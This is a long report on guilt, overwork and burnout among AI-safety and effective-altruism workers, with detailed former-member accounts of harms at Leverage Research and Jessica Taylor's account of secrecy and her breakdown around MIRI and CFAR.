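Feeling powerless may make guilt and overwork worse. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* (2024) reports computer simulations in which an agent that underestimated its ability to prevent harm could develop compulsive behavior. Results from a simulated agent may not hold for people, but it is common in AI safety for a person to feel wholly responsible for an outcome and barely able to affect it.

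None of these experiments tested whether a moral community can give people OCD or scrupulosity. In a five-minute talk in 2019, an effective altruist with scrupulosity suggested that EA attracts scrupulous people and also contributes to their scrupulosity by surrounding them with others like themselves. EA had also made the speaker feel responsible for things that would never otherwise have come up, "such as picking the most effective career or the entire future".

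The speaker traced the habit back to childhood, when giving up meat relieved a great deal of guilt at once and seemed to prove that the right rule could cure any distress. Later, one of the speaker's compulsions was self-doubt. This was hard to recognize as a problem among scientists and rationalists, who tend to admire people for admitting they might be wrong.

But the speaker also said EA had helped. Setting priorities means accepting from the start that some things won't get done and that nobody's record will be perfect. EA also respected self-care more than other moral communities the speaker had belonged to. The trouble was the instruction to maximize, which the speaker called "our whole thing".

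### Overcommitment at work

Researchers who study ordinary jobs use a related idea, overcommitment, which roughly means being unable to let go of work. It comes from the sociologist Johannes Siegrist's model of work stress, in which people suffer when they put in far more effort than they get back in pay, esteem, security or promotion. Overcommitment is the part of the strain that comes from the workers themselves.

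Overcommitment and burnout very often occur together in surveys that measure both at the same time. In *Work stress and burnout among radiology nurses* (2025), 49 of the 60 overcommitted nurses had moderate to severe burnout, compared with 36 of the other 159. After the researchers adjusted for the nurses' backgrounds, the odds of burnout were about 15 times as high for the overcommitted nurses, though the margin of error was very wide (roughly 6 to 41 times). *The association between effort-reward imbalance and job burnout among emergency nurses* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between overcommitment and burnout.

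Those are large effects, but a single survey can't show whether overcommitment or exhaustion came first. One item on the overcommitment scale is "At work, I am often pressed for time", and an exhausted nurse who has fallen behind would agree with it too.

For *Relationship Between Effort-Reward Imbalance, Over-Commitment and Occupational Burnout in the General Population*, Shoman, Ranjbar and colleagues (2023) surveyed 575 workers in Lausanne twice, a little under four years apart. Among people who started out equally exhausted, those who scored one standard deviation higher on overcommitment were later only 0.05 of a standard deviation more exhausted, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers also adjusted for personality, psychiatric history and social support, the difference fell to 0.02. Earlier burnout was the best predictor of later burnout.

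This is better evidence than the nurse surveys, and it should lower confidence that overcommitment leads to burnout, but it doesn't rule that out. The workers were 55 on average and only 6% changed occupation between the surveys, so any damage may have happened years earlier. The study also left out people who had stopped working more than a year before the second survey, which could easily have excluded some who burned out and quit.

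Caring about a job may also protect people. *Burnout in mental health services in Ireland during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) found more burnout among overcommitted staff, but it also cites the older view that commitment gives people meaning and helps them through difficult conditions. The finding and the older view could both be true if the harm comes from being unable to stop working.

### How a deadline changes the sum

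A short deadline gives people a new argument for overwork, which is that they can wear themselves out because they won't be needed for long. If two people both work 50 weeks a year, one who works 60 hours a week for two years and then quits for good puts in 6,000 hours. The other, working 40 hours a week until the deadline, reaches that total in three years, so the first person does more only if the deadline is less than three years away.

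| | Two years left | Ten years left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 hours a week, then quitting after two years | 6,000 hours | 6,000 hours |
| 40 hours a week throughout | 4,000 hours | 20,000 hours |

The sprinter does less than a third as much work as the steady worker if ten years are left, the same amount if three are left, and 50% more if two are left.

Nobody knows the date, so a planner has to consider both short and long deadlines. If the deadline is either two years away or ten, sprinting gives more hours of work on average only when the chance of two years is above 87.5%. At even odds, sprinting is better only if an hour of work in the two-year case is worth more than seven times as much as an hour in the ten-year case.

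Some people think work counts for more if AI is coming soon. A commenter on *Broad timelines* (2026) argued that most people should focus on short timelines, meaning estimates that put advanced AI only a few years away. The commenter reasoned that on short timelines fewer people have had time to join the field, the risk is greater, and planning is easier because less will have changed. The commenter also expected people to think better about nearer events. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the research group calls a rough note, disputes the general claim. Even if the commenter is right, it seems unlikely that work would count for seven times as much.

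The table also makes the crude assumption that every hour is equally good, which overstates how much the sprinter gets done. On the other hand, some people can work 60 hours a week for ten years, which adds up to 30,000 hours. Another crude assumption is that work becomes useless after a single date. *Cutting AI safety down to size*, an EA Forum post that calls inflated urgency "a recipe for burnout", disputes this. It argues that the harms from AI will arrive at different speeds and that people can undo some of them, so it recommends planning around the moments when somebody can still intervene.

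Estimates of the time left can also shorten suddenly, as they did around MIRI in 2017, or run out with the work unfinished. In 2009, Anna Salamon told herself that she needed to work hard for only about five years, or maybe ten, because by then she would be a negligible part of the effort, and that she could cut corners in the meantime. Thirteen years later, she still didn't think she was negligible. When deadlines keep moving, a person can make a reasonable case for a two-year sprint several times in a row.

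### Two ways to face an emergency

In 2022 Yudkowsky and Salamon each published advice on how to live with a danger this large. Yudkowsky's post, published on 1 April, announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, noted that he had also said most of it on days other than April Fools' Day. According to a comment that he and Soares endorsed, only the title and final answer of Yudkowsky's post were jokes.

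Yudkowsky thought that humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment. He worried that people who needed to believe in success would either give up or start betting on schemes that couldn't work. So he offered them a goal they could reach, helping humanity die with a little more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds earns one point. Going from a 1% chance to about 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%, even though the second improvement saves about 17 times as many lives in expectation. His scale lets someone in a nearly hopeless position see their work as an achievement.

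Unlike Harry's rule, which gives no credit until the girls are permanently safe, the dignity rule gives credit for every small improvement, which could be a great relief to a scrupulous reader. But Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who fights marginally longer dies with marginally more dignity, so there is always more credit to earn and still no amount that is enough.

Yudkowsky did allow himself some rest. He had worked hardest when he thought the odds were nearer even, because a given improvement in the odds changes the probability most there. He had knowingly borrowed against his future to do it and burned himself out to some degree, and he didn't regret this. Now he was trying a little less hard, and he felt he had earned it. That justification works for someone who had been at it for two decades, but not for a student who has just arrived and hasn't earned any rest yet.

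Readers disagreed about how the post would affect people. One said that aiming for dignity felt like giving up, and that he wouldn't fight nearly as hard for it. Another concluded from it that nobody knew what to do, and so decided to try to solve alignment. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* interpreted it as a practical tool for people who would otherwise lie in bed all day, since hopelessness often makes people do nothing. *Don't die with dignity* suggested thinking instead like a *Magic: The Gathering* player who knows they are losing badly but keeps watching for the few cards that could still win.

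In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (July 2022) begins with people who had told her they were putting parts of their lives on hold because AI was an emergency. She asks how long an emergency will last and whether you know what would fix it. Skipping sleep makes sense if you have five hours to fix something, but very little sense if you have a year. If you'll lose your home unless you pay the mortgage, a mind-numbing second job may be worth it. But if you don't know what would help, you are better off staying healthy, curious and generally capable, because you can't tell which abilities you will need.

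She wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period for AI was two years away or more than thirty. Her case rested mainly on her belief that nobody had an accurate understanding of how to make AI safe. She had seen effective altruists burning themselves out on more or less random machine learning internships, and thought this made no sense.

Unlike Yudkowsky's permission to rest, this applies to newcomers as well. But most of it still defends hobbies and friendships as useful, a justification that had already gone badly for the memoirist. Salamon seems to have seen the problem. She opposed giving up romance or children for the sake of AI risk, admitted that this was her hardest opinion to justify, and said that setting aside your deepest personal goals can damage your ability to care about anything.

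Salamon was speaking partly from experience. In the comments, she wrote that around 2016 she had very much wanted a child, but decided she probably shouldn't have one because AI might come soon and she could help. She examined her feelings with every technique she knew and consulted friends, most of whom thought she seemed fine. She ended up in what she called "a sort of bleached out depression", which she found very hard to notice from the inside and traced partly to that decision. If she is right about the cause, careful self-examination and asking friends are not reliable safeguards.

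She also theorized that so many things get called emergencies because messages telling people to drop everything spread faster than calmer ones, and people in a hurry don't check them well. One reader admitted to finding emergencies attractive because it's obvious what to do in one, and you don't have to make difficult choices about the rest of your life.

### Sprinting or pacing

A commenter on Salamon's essay made the best case for sprinting, and thought a high level of burnout might be acceptable. Some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. If many more people will join the field later, the commenter argued, such a person might do the most good by trying 60 hours now, even if they burn out and leave alignment work permanently.

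Salamon agreed that this would make sense if one engineering project mattered and the person was needed for only a year or two, but she didn't think that was the situation. Newcomers get better with practice, and the work needs people who notice when a project has stopped making sense. She expected people working 35 hours a week to notice this more often than people working 60. She made an exception for short bursts and for people who want to test their limits. Another commenter thought it unwise to take a 60-hour job just to see whether you burn out, and suggested trying several jobs to find one you could do for 60 hours a week.

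Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, liked the essay but thought that many people need to hear nearly the opposite. In his view, they ask too little of themselves, aren't fragile, and could do much more without first sorting out all their personal problems. He also disliked the habit of treating AI and ordinary life as separate subjects, since people who want their children to grow up have a personal reason to work on AI risk. Salamon accepted that both are part of the same world, but doubted that people's feelings always match their arguments.

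In *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026), Elias Schmied gives a reason to try less hard that doesn't depend on burnout and applies even to people who thrive on long hours. He argues that people working on AI safety can't be sure they are doing more good than harm, because a bad regulation could make things worse and safety research could speed up AI. The harder people push towards a goal, he says, the more they bend the evidence to justify it and the less time they have to wonder whether they're wrong. One reader replied that a group can reason well even if its members are biased, as a court does when it hears two committed lawyers. Schmied doubted that this would happen in AI safety, because nobody gets direct feedback about their effect on the distant future and ideas can gain status for reasons other than being right. He also guessed that the hardest workers tend to have the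 most influence. He said that the case for trying even harder might outweigh his argument.

Others have looked for ways to take short timelines seriously without letting them govern their personal lives. In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, Sarah recommends working in the "Fast World", where AI may transform everything within a few years, but not living there. When a friend gets engaged, she wants to imagine decades of marriage, because that's what being happy for them involves. She admits this is a kind of denial.

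In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), CFAR co-founder Valentine Smith suggested that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and things feel much as they did when he was writing. One reader objected that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, so they would learn little from a quiet 2028. On those dates, the person working 40 hours a week is well ahead in the table.

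Pacing oneself has a drawback if the shortest estimates of the time left are right. When *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* told readers to settle in for a long war, a commenter asked whether that meant giving up on the scenarios with the least time left. Another commenter asked whether people who say they are working on those scenarios are actually working, or are panicking and talking themselves out of anything that takes longer.

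Hard work doesn't have to depend on the deadline. One LessWrong user had been working about as hard as they knew how since 2015, and expected to do the same if their timelines became five years shorter or fifteen years longer. They had sometimes been depressed or burnt out, but they were doing what they wanted, and fixing their own problems had let them work harder than when they started.

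## What did former members of Leverage Research report?

Leverage Research's main research programme became fixing people's problems so that they could achieve more. In its history of Leverage 1.0, Leverage Research (2023) calls the project "an attempt at heroic responsibility". Geoff Anders and many of his staff took this to mean that no problem was definitely too hard for them. Former members disagree about what working this way was like and how many people it hurt.

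### Connection Theory and the ten "masters"

Anders devised Connection Theory in 2008, before he founded Leverage. According to the theory, people act to achieve certain basic goals, and a bad habit persists because the person believes, perhaps without realizing it, that the habit serves one of those goals. Charting was meant to find that belief, so that the person could change it or find another way to reach the goal.

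Anders gave an example from his own life in an early discussion on LessWrong. For at least two years he had spent one to three hours a day reading news sites. After charting himself, he predicted that he would stop if he found another way to learn about the world that didn't interfere with his other goals. In January 2009 he found one and stopped. He acknowledged that willpower could also explain this. He thought Connection Theory was false, but cared more about whether it was useful.

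The larger hope was that researchers could use what they learned about people to become better researchers, and then learn still more. This resembles the argument about self-improving AI that worried people at MIRI, with humans in place of machines. That possibility was also a reason for secrecy, since staff didn't know how powerful their techniques might become or who might misuse them.

Leverage also had to satisfy its funders. According to Laurenson, Anders promised Peter Thiel at a 2017 fundraising meeting for Paradigm Academy that within three years his team would produce ten "masters", people who excelled at some discipline. The team would recruit these people or create them with Leverage's techniques. At least four people inside Leverage, including Anders, came to hold the title. One former member said the title made them look so good that colleagues didn't see problems with their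 character and ethics.

Staff had seen changes that made the promise seem realistic. A researcher who had had cluster headaches since she was seven charted her beliefs about a nerve in her head. More than eight years later, she told Laurenson that she no longer lost days to the pain. Others used charting to get higher scores in a computer game that depends on fast reflexes. When a colleague with a background in cognitive science raised doubts about his field, Anders asked him to imagine taking a pill and floating off the ground for five minutes. Anders then asked whether he would really need a controlled experiment if a second pill did the same thing.

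He wouldn't, but only because people never float off the ground without the pill. Headaches come and go by themselves, and people get better at computer games with practice, whether or not they try charting.

### Hours, warnings and secrets

Anders had written on LessWrong that he'd worked more than 13 hours a day for over two years, with only occasional days off. He credited Connection Theory for this and expected that others could do the same. Leverage Research acknowledges that some staff found the long hours difficult and had little life outside work to fall back on when the work went badly.

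By 2016, the recruiter warned each candidate about apparent side effects of the psychology programme, including physical shaking, severe depression and paranoia. A physicist who moved into the Leverage building in 2017 sometimes heard screaming and hysterical crying through the walls, and people assured him that this was a standard result of the programme. The warning let candidates make a more informed choice, but it may also have made alarming symptoms seem normal.

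People who lived together also had to keep secrets from one another. During Leverage's first training course for new staff, in 2015, Anders told established members to hide certain information from the trainees, who lived in the same building. Anders also told the trainees to try to find it out, but they failed.

### The anonymous post and a former employee's reply

The first of the 2021 accounts, *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, appeared anonymously on LessWrong in September. The writer had never worked at Leverage but had befriended several members between 2016 and 2018. Anders was looking for new funding, and the writer wanted people who dealt with him to know about Leverage's past. At least three former members said the post was true to their experience.

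A former employee, also anonymous, replied that it didn't match theirs.

| | *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* | The former employee's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Housing | Perhaps half the members lived in the Leverage building, and the group particularly encouraged new members to do so | Lived there at first for convenience, soon moved out, and nobody seemed bothered |
| Secrecy | Members signed an agreement not to publish almost anything, and one got a stern reprimand for starting a personal blog | The rules were looser than at ordinary companies and allowed personal blogs |
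| Debugging | Paid members had sessions with a trainer who also judged their work, and they trained other members | Sessions were optional, and staff chose their own trainers, who didn't evaluate their work or decide their pay |
| Purpose | To gain power and literally take over US or global government | To improve the world through social science and training |
| Other groups | Only Leverage had a plan that could possibly save the world | Remained optimistic about MIRI and donated to other organizations |

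A second former employee agreed with the reply, though neither claimed that everyone had been fine. The first knew of at least two colleagues who'd had seriously bad experiences, and tended to believe former members who reported harm. But they said Leverage was the best intellectual environment of their life, and that the worst part of working there was the hostility from rationalists and effective altruists, which included hate mail.

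Some of these differences probably depend on which team a person joined. The former employee believed that two smaller groups did expect their members to train one another. Members of those groups might have had little choice about who examined their minds. The two accounts of Leverage's purpose are harder to reconcile. The chart of Anders's plan includes "Determine the path to the best society" and "Amass sufficient resources", which could fit either account.

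The anonymous writer accepted that a whole social circle can believe something false, and removed the word "facts" from the title. But the writer said it was hard to be more specific without exposing sources who feared retaliation. Another commenter objected to a reported agreement that departing staff wouldn't speak badly of Leverage. The commenter asked how outsiders could form an accurate picture if former employees couldn't even say they disliked working there.

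Some people went through Leverage's training without choosing to join Leverage. In the summer of 2016, about 20 people, mostly of undergraduate age, took part in the Pareto Fellowship, which the Centre for Effective Altruism ran with Leverage's help. One fellow wrote that they didn't know Leverage was involved until they arrived and found they would be staying in its house. The fellow also thought the programme included psychological experiments that nobody had given informed consent to. The Centre apologized for not supervising the programme properly. Leverage Research says that participants reported very positive experiences and that it hired four of the 18 fellows.

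### Zoe Curzi's essay

Zoe Curzi, who was at Leverage from 2017 to 2019, published an essay of more than 8,000 words about the organization in October 2021. Unlike the anonymous writer, she used her own name and described what happened to her.

Curzi used the term "rarity narrative" for a group's belief that it alone, or almost alone, can do what is needed. Someone who thinks that only Leverage can save the world has to weigh taking a holiday, criticizing the organization or leaving it against everyone's future, which they wouldn't have to do if they thought another organization might succeed. When Anders apologized to Curzi, he wrote that it was terrible she had felt that Leverage's narratives compromised her funding, her ability to rest or take time off, and her choices about her own mind.

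Curzi also wrote that she spent many months in near-constant terror of other people invading her mind. For months, she prayed for hours most nights to get rid of "demons" that she felt she had picked up from other members. Some of her colleagues used that word for presences they sensed in their minds during the psychological work, and some thought these could pass from one person to another. Curzi wrote that this sounded insane because it was. After leaving, she had many symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and many of the after-effects that people report after leaving cults.

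Former colleagues told Laurenson that they supported Curzi, and some were grateful to her for breaking the silence. But many thought she had described other members inaccurately. One person from her working group respected her experience but remembered many of the specifics as the opposite of what she wrote. Others admitted holding what they called séances but felt she had misrepresented them. These objections mostly concern what other people did and believed, and bear less on her account of her own fear.

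Anders at first accepted the criticism. He called the essay basically honest, said he didn't plan to defend himself, and told Curzi that what had happened to her was in some way his fault. He particularly blamed his own arrogance. He wrote that the group had made room for "extreme and harmful narratives" by ignoring ordinary advice and shutting out society. In a separate letter, he offered to reimburse the therapy costs of anyone who had worked for Leverage or its linked organizations. Leverage's official position later hardened. In its 2023 history, Leverage accepts that Curzi had genuine negative experiences but disputes much of the substance of her account.

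### Cathleen's defence

In December 2021 Leverage's former head of operations, who goes by her first name, Cathleen, published *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*. Leverage calls it the most extensive and accurate account so far. She thought Anders had designed a remarkably productive research programme, and that untrained people had discovered a great deal about the mind in a few years. She described its ambition as something like 2,000 highly effective, benevolent people who, unlike Elon Musk, could get along with others. She found it implausible that Leverage's leaders had spent six years trying to brainwash people, succeeded in the seventh, and then shut the project down.

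Cathleen had kept Leverage running, but she said the people she supported turned against her at some point, and she never found out why. They left her out of things and blamed her for shortcomings instead of working on solutions with her. Her trainers had come to believe something negative about her "mental setup", which people sometimes hinted at but never explained. She said only one person from Leverage had since got in touch to see how she was.

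Her experience suggests that amateur therapy among colleagues can be dangerous even if nobody is forced to take part. A therapist who forms a wrong idea about a client usually doesn't work with the client's friends. At Leverage, a trainer's theory about someone could affect how others there saw that person, who couldn't dispute it because nobody would say what it was. Readers who admired Cathleen's work thought she had burned herself out keeping the organization going.

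Cathleen also wrote that the end of Leverage was especially bad for people who had relied on it for their friends, income, romantic prospects and chance to improve the world. They lost much of this at once. When Anders dissolved the project, staff got a month's notice and in some cases a little money to tide them over.

She thought neighbouring communities had treated Leverage unfairly and hadn't taken its ideas seriously. A LessWrong reader answered that people there had discussed Connection Theory at length years earlier. Yudkowsky had asked what it predicted that mainstream cognitive science didn't. By this reader's account, Anders replied that it made no general predictions, but that a detailed chart of a person allowed good predictions about them. Another participant had pointed out that learning that much about someone makes them easier to predict whether or not the theory is true.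 The reader thought Anders had received useful criticism and then looked for people who were easier to impress.

### The 2018 safety meeting and the "Intention War"

Laurenson's article, published around 1 July 2026, gives the most detailed account of how the psychology programme broke down. In 2015 a funder interested in energy healing introduced staff to a healer. Leverage then studied several kinds of "bodywork", which could mean massage, a hand resting on someone's back or gestures near their body. The former employee who defended Leverage said that touching was minimal and consensual, and that researchers disagreed about whether any of the bodywork worked.

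By mid-2018 people were using the word "emergency" when a colleague was screaming or convulsing and needed hours or days of help. On 4 July a researcher known for her skill at bodywork called a safety meeting. She brought a list of effects she had seen, including bad headaches, fever, fear and being unable to stand other people's company. Her colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis, rashes and persistent unpleasant mental images. She was horrified and recommended slowing down.

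Anders rebuked her soon afterwards, and neither of them denies that she got into trouble for raising the alarm. She says he suggested that she had done something bad by making people less willing to experiment. Anders says he thought that she and her friends were trying to monopolize bodywork. Laurenson suspects that money was behind the rebuke, because bodywork impressed funders quickly and Anders still had to deliver his ten masters.

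The researcher thought about leaving but stayed because she expected things to get really bad and didn't want to abandon her colleagues. Several others told Laurenson they had exhausted themselves and done things they thought were psychologically dangerous because they cared about one another and wanted Leverage to survive.

Personal betrayals made things worse. In April 2018, an employee who was romantically involved with Anders discovered that he was secretly seeing another colleague. Anders told Laurenson that this was the worst thing he had done, and that he had reasoned much less well during that period, perhaps because of the psychological experiments. Many members believed that his relationships affected who got resources.

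Late that year, the group entered several months that former members call the "Intention War". Researchers had begun to speak of "intention objects", things they perceived in the mind's eye that sometimes seemed to have a will of their own. Some people decided that these objects were contagious. One man's colleagues told him that he was passing objects to them without knowing it. He couldn't sense any himself, but they said that they could. They asked him to stop seeing a good friend, and he refused and left the group.

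He later compared the situation to a dispute between someone who believes in germs and wants to keep their distance, and someone who doesn't believe in germs and can't see why. People who disagree about germs can look through a microscope, but a person accused of carrying an intention object at Leverage had no way to prove that they weren't. Even if they felt fine, they might have been carrying one without noticing.

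Some colleagues claimed that they could read information from a person standing several feet away, so one member suggested testing whether they could tell if someone was behind a wall. Their examples never satisfied him, because he could always think of another way they might have got the information. He still believes there was some truth to their claims.

In *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'*, Laurenson is unusually open about her own position. She says she withdrew the article from New York Magazine because she felt any version published there would be subtly hostile to Leverage and to spiritual interests she shares. She recorded sixteen interviews with Anders, had many friends among the former members, and had done a little paid work for a coaching programme that two of her sources founded. The researcher who called the safety meeting later married the physicist,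 Laurenson's close friend, so two of the article's main witnesses aren't independent of each other. Fact-checkers could confirm what people said and many of the events, but they couldn't correct for the effect of her friendships on the article.

### Did anyone have a psychotic break?

Curzi wrote that she believed at least one person had a "full-on psychic break", which Laurenson thinks meant a psychotic break. Laurenson contacted the person she thought Curzi most likely had in mind, who denied having had one and said they had communicated strangely because that was normal in the psychology programme. The person's boss said they had seemed fine and done their job. Laurenson also noted that nobody claims a professional diagnosed anyone at Leverage with a psychotic break, and concluded that there was little evidence of one.

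Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and was once an intern at Leverage, disagreed on Twitter. He wrote that several people there clearly had what he would call psychotic breaks, and he disliked how casually the article dismissed Curzi's essay.

The lack of a diagnosis is weak evidence against psychosis, because many people at Leverage took their problems to each other instead of to a professional. Colleagues can also miss psychosis. In the discussion of *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, one commenter remembered an acquaintance who said that God was talking to him through his cereal box, which a friend took as a metaphor. That mistake would be even easier to make at Leverage, where people talked about demons.

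But outsiders can make the opposite mistake. Commenters in the same discussion argued about a man at Leverage who reportedly believed that the philosopher Immanuel Kant was teaching him live across time. One thought he was obviously having a breakdown. Another guessed that his colleagues saw Kant as a kind of imaginary adviser, and that the man had found the adviser more useful when he treated it as real. Habryka's comments don't identify the people he meant or describe their symptoms, so they don't settle the question either. The evidence that people suffered badly is much better. The physicist told Laurenson that he had catatonic episodes in 2018, and he still has panic attacks so severe that he can't drive.

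Habryka thought that almost everything in the article was literally true, but that it emphasized the wrong things. He alleged that Leverage had put spies in other organizations and tried to take over the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that its staff had told an enormous number of lies. The article covered none of this. He also thought it made the collapse sound like nobody's fault, as if the members had run into ancient magic.

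Leverage Research instead describes its conflict with EA leaders as mainly a competition to hire talented people. It also has a grievance against Habryka because, it says, he privately told someone that he didn't want funders he considered rationalist to support Leverage. Habryka's allegations of spying and lying are serious, but he gave no details in these comments that would let a reader check them.

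### Leverage's inquiry

Leverage carried out its own inquiry and published the report in April 2022. It found that people's experiences had generally been positive, but that three to five of the roughly 45 people on the project had had very negative ones, or about 7 to 11%. Leverage's later history attributes seven mistakes to the report:

- having no specific vision for the organization
- too little central organization and support
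- too little contact with the public
- disdain for conventional wisdom
- too much tolerance for conflict
- paying too little attention to whether people suited the work
- relying too much on psychological solutions

The list is substantial, and several items match what critics had said. But Leverage was investigating itself, and its count of three to five people depends on what it considered "very negative". Cathleen, who wrote the longest defence of Leverage, is one of them, and so is Curzi. The physicist and the researcher who called the safety meeting both took part in the inquiry, felt bitterly disappointed, and now say that it whitewashed Leverage. Neither feels fully recovered. If the inquiry counted them too, four of the five people in its highest estimate have spoken publicly, and Laurenson reports that some other former members feel similarly.

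### Jeff Kaufman's explanation and his bet

Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist who had known several of Leverage's founders in Boston, was more interested in why the research had produced so little than in the demons. He wrote his analysis in December 2021, after reading Cathleen's essay, and published it in October 2022. He had read the Connection Theory paper and four research reports that Anders had released. He found nothing to support the claims of major discoveries and thought Leverage had most likely made none.

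Kaufman's explanation is that Leverage lost its sources of outside feedback. Connection Theory got a cooler reception than the group had hoped, and Leverage stopped treating publication as a way to test its ideas. Its members lived and worked together, developed their own methods and vocabulary, and soon felt that outsiders didn't know enough to judge the work. They could move faster without having to explain themselves, but they could no longer tell whether their discoveries were new or valuable. Kaufman didn't think they were poor thinkers. He expects anyone without good feedback to do a lot of useless work while believing it's useful, and said he had worried about AI safety research around 2015 for the same reason.

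Leverage's funding doesn't show that its funders had checked the results, though Cathleen and others had argued that capable investors wouldn't have kept paying for worthless research. Funders like Leverage's often back many long shots in the hope that one succeeds, and Leverage's funders weren't experts in psychology.

Kaufman used the loss of outside feedback to explain Leverage's weak research, but it could also help explain the harm. When a newcomer heard screaming through the wall, the people running the programme said it was normal, and an insider who tried to slow the work down got a rebuke. Anders came close to this explanation for the harm when he told Curzi that the group had blocked out society, but he didn't accept Kaufman's conclusion about the research. Leverage corrected several errors in Kaufman's draft, and the two sides exchanged more than 10,000 words of email without agreeing.

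So they made a bet. Anders wins if, by 1 October 2032, a Leverage paper based mainly on its research from before 2019 has at least 100 citations from people who never worked there. The loser will give $100 to a charity of the winner's choice. A hundred citations is a fairly low bar for a paper that founds a new field. Kaufman's example of such a paper, on practical problems in AI safety, had 1,644 citations after six years.

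## What did Jessica Taylor and others report about MIRI and CFAR?

Soon after Zoe Curzi's essay about Leverage appeared in October 2021, a writer known as Aella commented that established rationalist communities had excellent norms that prevented such problems. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, thought that was definitely false. She wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that most of what people found bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR at about the same time. In December she published a longer account, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), which says much more about her job and her breakdown. Many people who had worked at MIRI or CFAR replied, so readers can compare much of her story with what others remember.

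### Short timelines and secrecy

When Taylor joined, some people already worried that MIRI was a cult. Its members held unusual beliefs and thought the world's future depended on a small group that included many of them. This didn't bother her, because she thought that unusual beliefs could be reasonable and that research few people do had sometimes changed history. She thinks she did some of her best research there, including work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

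The mood changed in early 2017, not long after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion at Go. At a conference at Asilomar, in California, Taylor heard another attendee remark on a "short timelines bug" going around. A prominent researcher was apparently convincing people that AI would reach human level in 5 to 15 years. Leaders at MIRI and CFAR shortened their timelines too. One person noticed that his estimates only ever got shorter, so he decided to make the whole change at once.

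That rule makes sense for one person, who may as well believe now what they already expect to believe next year. But a group's estimates can also keep falling because its members are persuading one another, and then following the trend makes the mistake bigger. PhoenixFriend, a pseudonymous critic of CFAR, later alleged that when Anna Salamon shortened her timelines, many employees and volunteers followed her almost overnight. The person who ran CFAR's main workshops around that time could neither confirm nor deny this.

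The period covered by the researcher's estimate hasn't ended, so the estimate may turn out to be right. Taylor's complaint is mainly about how people behaved once they believed it. Many of her colleagues moved to secret projects, about which she learned almost nothing. She says researchers were told not even to ask what a colleague was working on, because someone with a secret project might have to admit having one. Instead, they were supposed to talk to Nate Soares, who would introduce people with similar projects. MIRI didn't publicly announce its policy of private research until November 2018, well over a year after she left.

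Taylor thought AI was further off than MIRI's leaders did, and she considered writing a blog post that would estimate when it would arrive. People discouraged her on the grounds that a real discussion of the subject among rationalists would make AI come sooner, which would be more dangerous. She later published forecasting work much like the post she'd had in mind, and invites readers to judge how dangerous it is. Someone in the community also told her that if she doubted short timelines, she must think she was a better judge of reasoning than Yudkowsky. (Taylor later added that Yudkowsky himself would strongly reject that argument.)

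Worry about infohazards could justify some of this secrecy, but MIRI was also asking staff and donors to accept extraordinary claims about its importance. Taylor points out that it withheld the information they needed to judge whether those claims were true and whether the secrecy was justified. *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* (2025) argues that the community derailed the discussion of this complaint instead of answering it. Much of the discussion did turn to the cause of Taylor's breakdown, but at least one of her MIRI colleagues answered the complaint directly.

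### "Uniquely my job"

Taylor's sense of responsibility grew over time. She kept noticing ways other people weren't up to solving the alignment problem, and she had special skills, so she concluded that "it was uniquely my job to solve the problem." Other researchers at MIRI could have reached the same conclusion about themselves by the same reasoning, though at most one of them could have been right.

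A conversation with Soares added to the pressure. As Taylor remembers it, he told her that the pieces for human-level AI probably existed already and somebody just had to put them together. He didn't say how, because that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out and said she could. Even with her training in machine learning, Taylor had no idea how to do it. She compares the request to a final project for a machine learning class in which the student has to design a working human-level AI without hints.

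Soares replied that he hadn't meant the pieces very probably existed, and hadn't expected either himself or Taylor to find a working design. Several readers thought he had wanted a flawed design that would help guide research. Taylor still thinks her interpretation was reasonable at the time. Only the two of them know what he said, and they may both be remembering it honestly.

Her job also included thinking about AI strategy, which meant considering some scenarios much worse than extinction. For example, if an AI contained an accurate description of what people value, an error that reversed a single sign in its instructions might make it produce whatever they value least. Yudkowsky took this seriously enough to write about designs that would avoid it, and Soares talked about "hellscapes" that an AI might create if it understood only part of what people care about. Taylor and her colleagues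 thought such outcomes were unlikely but bad enough to plan for.

Someone who believes all this has reason to worry about her own character, because even a little malice could matter enormously in a person who might one day help build such a system. The secrecy made Taylor worry more, because she thought that keeping researchers from talking to each other made more sense if they had bad motives than good ones. She spent a lot of time wondering whether hers were bad. For more than a year, people had encouraged her to take seriously the idea that a blog post could destroy the world, and she came to believe that she could destroy it herself through subtle movements of her mind.

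Taylor was also afraid of MIRI. A Google employee had passed on a rumor that researchers there had once discussed assassinating people who came too close to building AI. Taylor never heard such a discussion herself, and a rumor is poor evidence that one took place. She imagined a MIRI executive killing her, though she says she would have bet strongly against it.

The best example Taylor can give of MIRI's leaders looking after her mental health is that they referred her to Salamon, who could teach her how to cope with keeping secrets. Taylor didn't go because she didn't trust Salamon to put helping her ahead of loyalty to other people.

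### The breakdown in October 2017

Taylor left MIRI in June 2017. Three or four months later she took a psychedelic drug in Berkeley, as part of trying to fix several deep mental problems at once, and then went three nights without sleep. She began to hallucinate and got lost walking around town. Friends looked after her at home for about a week.

Some of what they did made her more afraid. They wouldn't consider her well until she slept, so she became anxious about sleeping, which made it harder to sleep. One friend asked her to prove a mathematical formula. She gave a geometric argument but couldn't produce the algebraic one he wanted, and she believes he and others took this as a sign that she couldn't reason. Days later she tried to write a very simple program and couldn't get it to work, which distressed her greatly.

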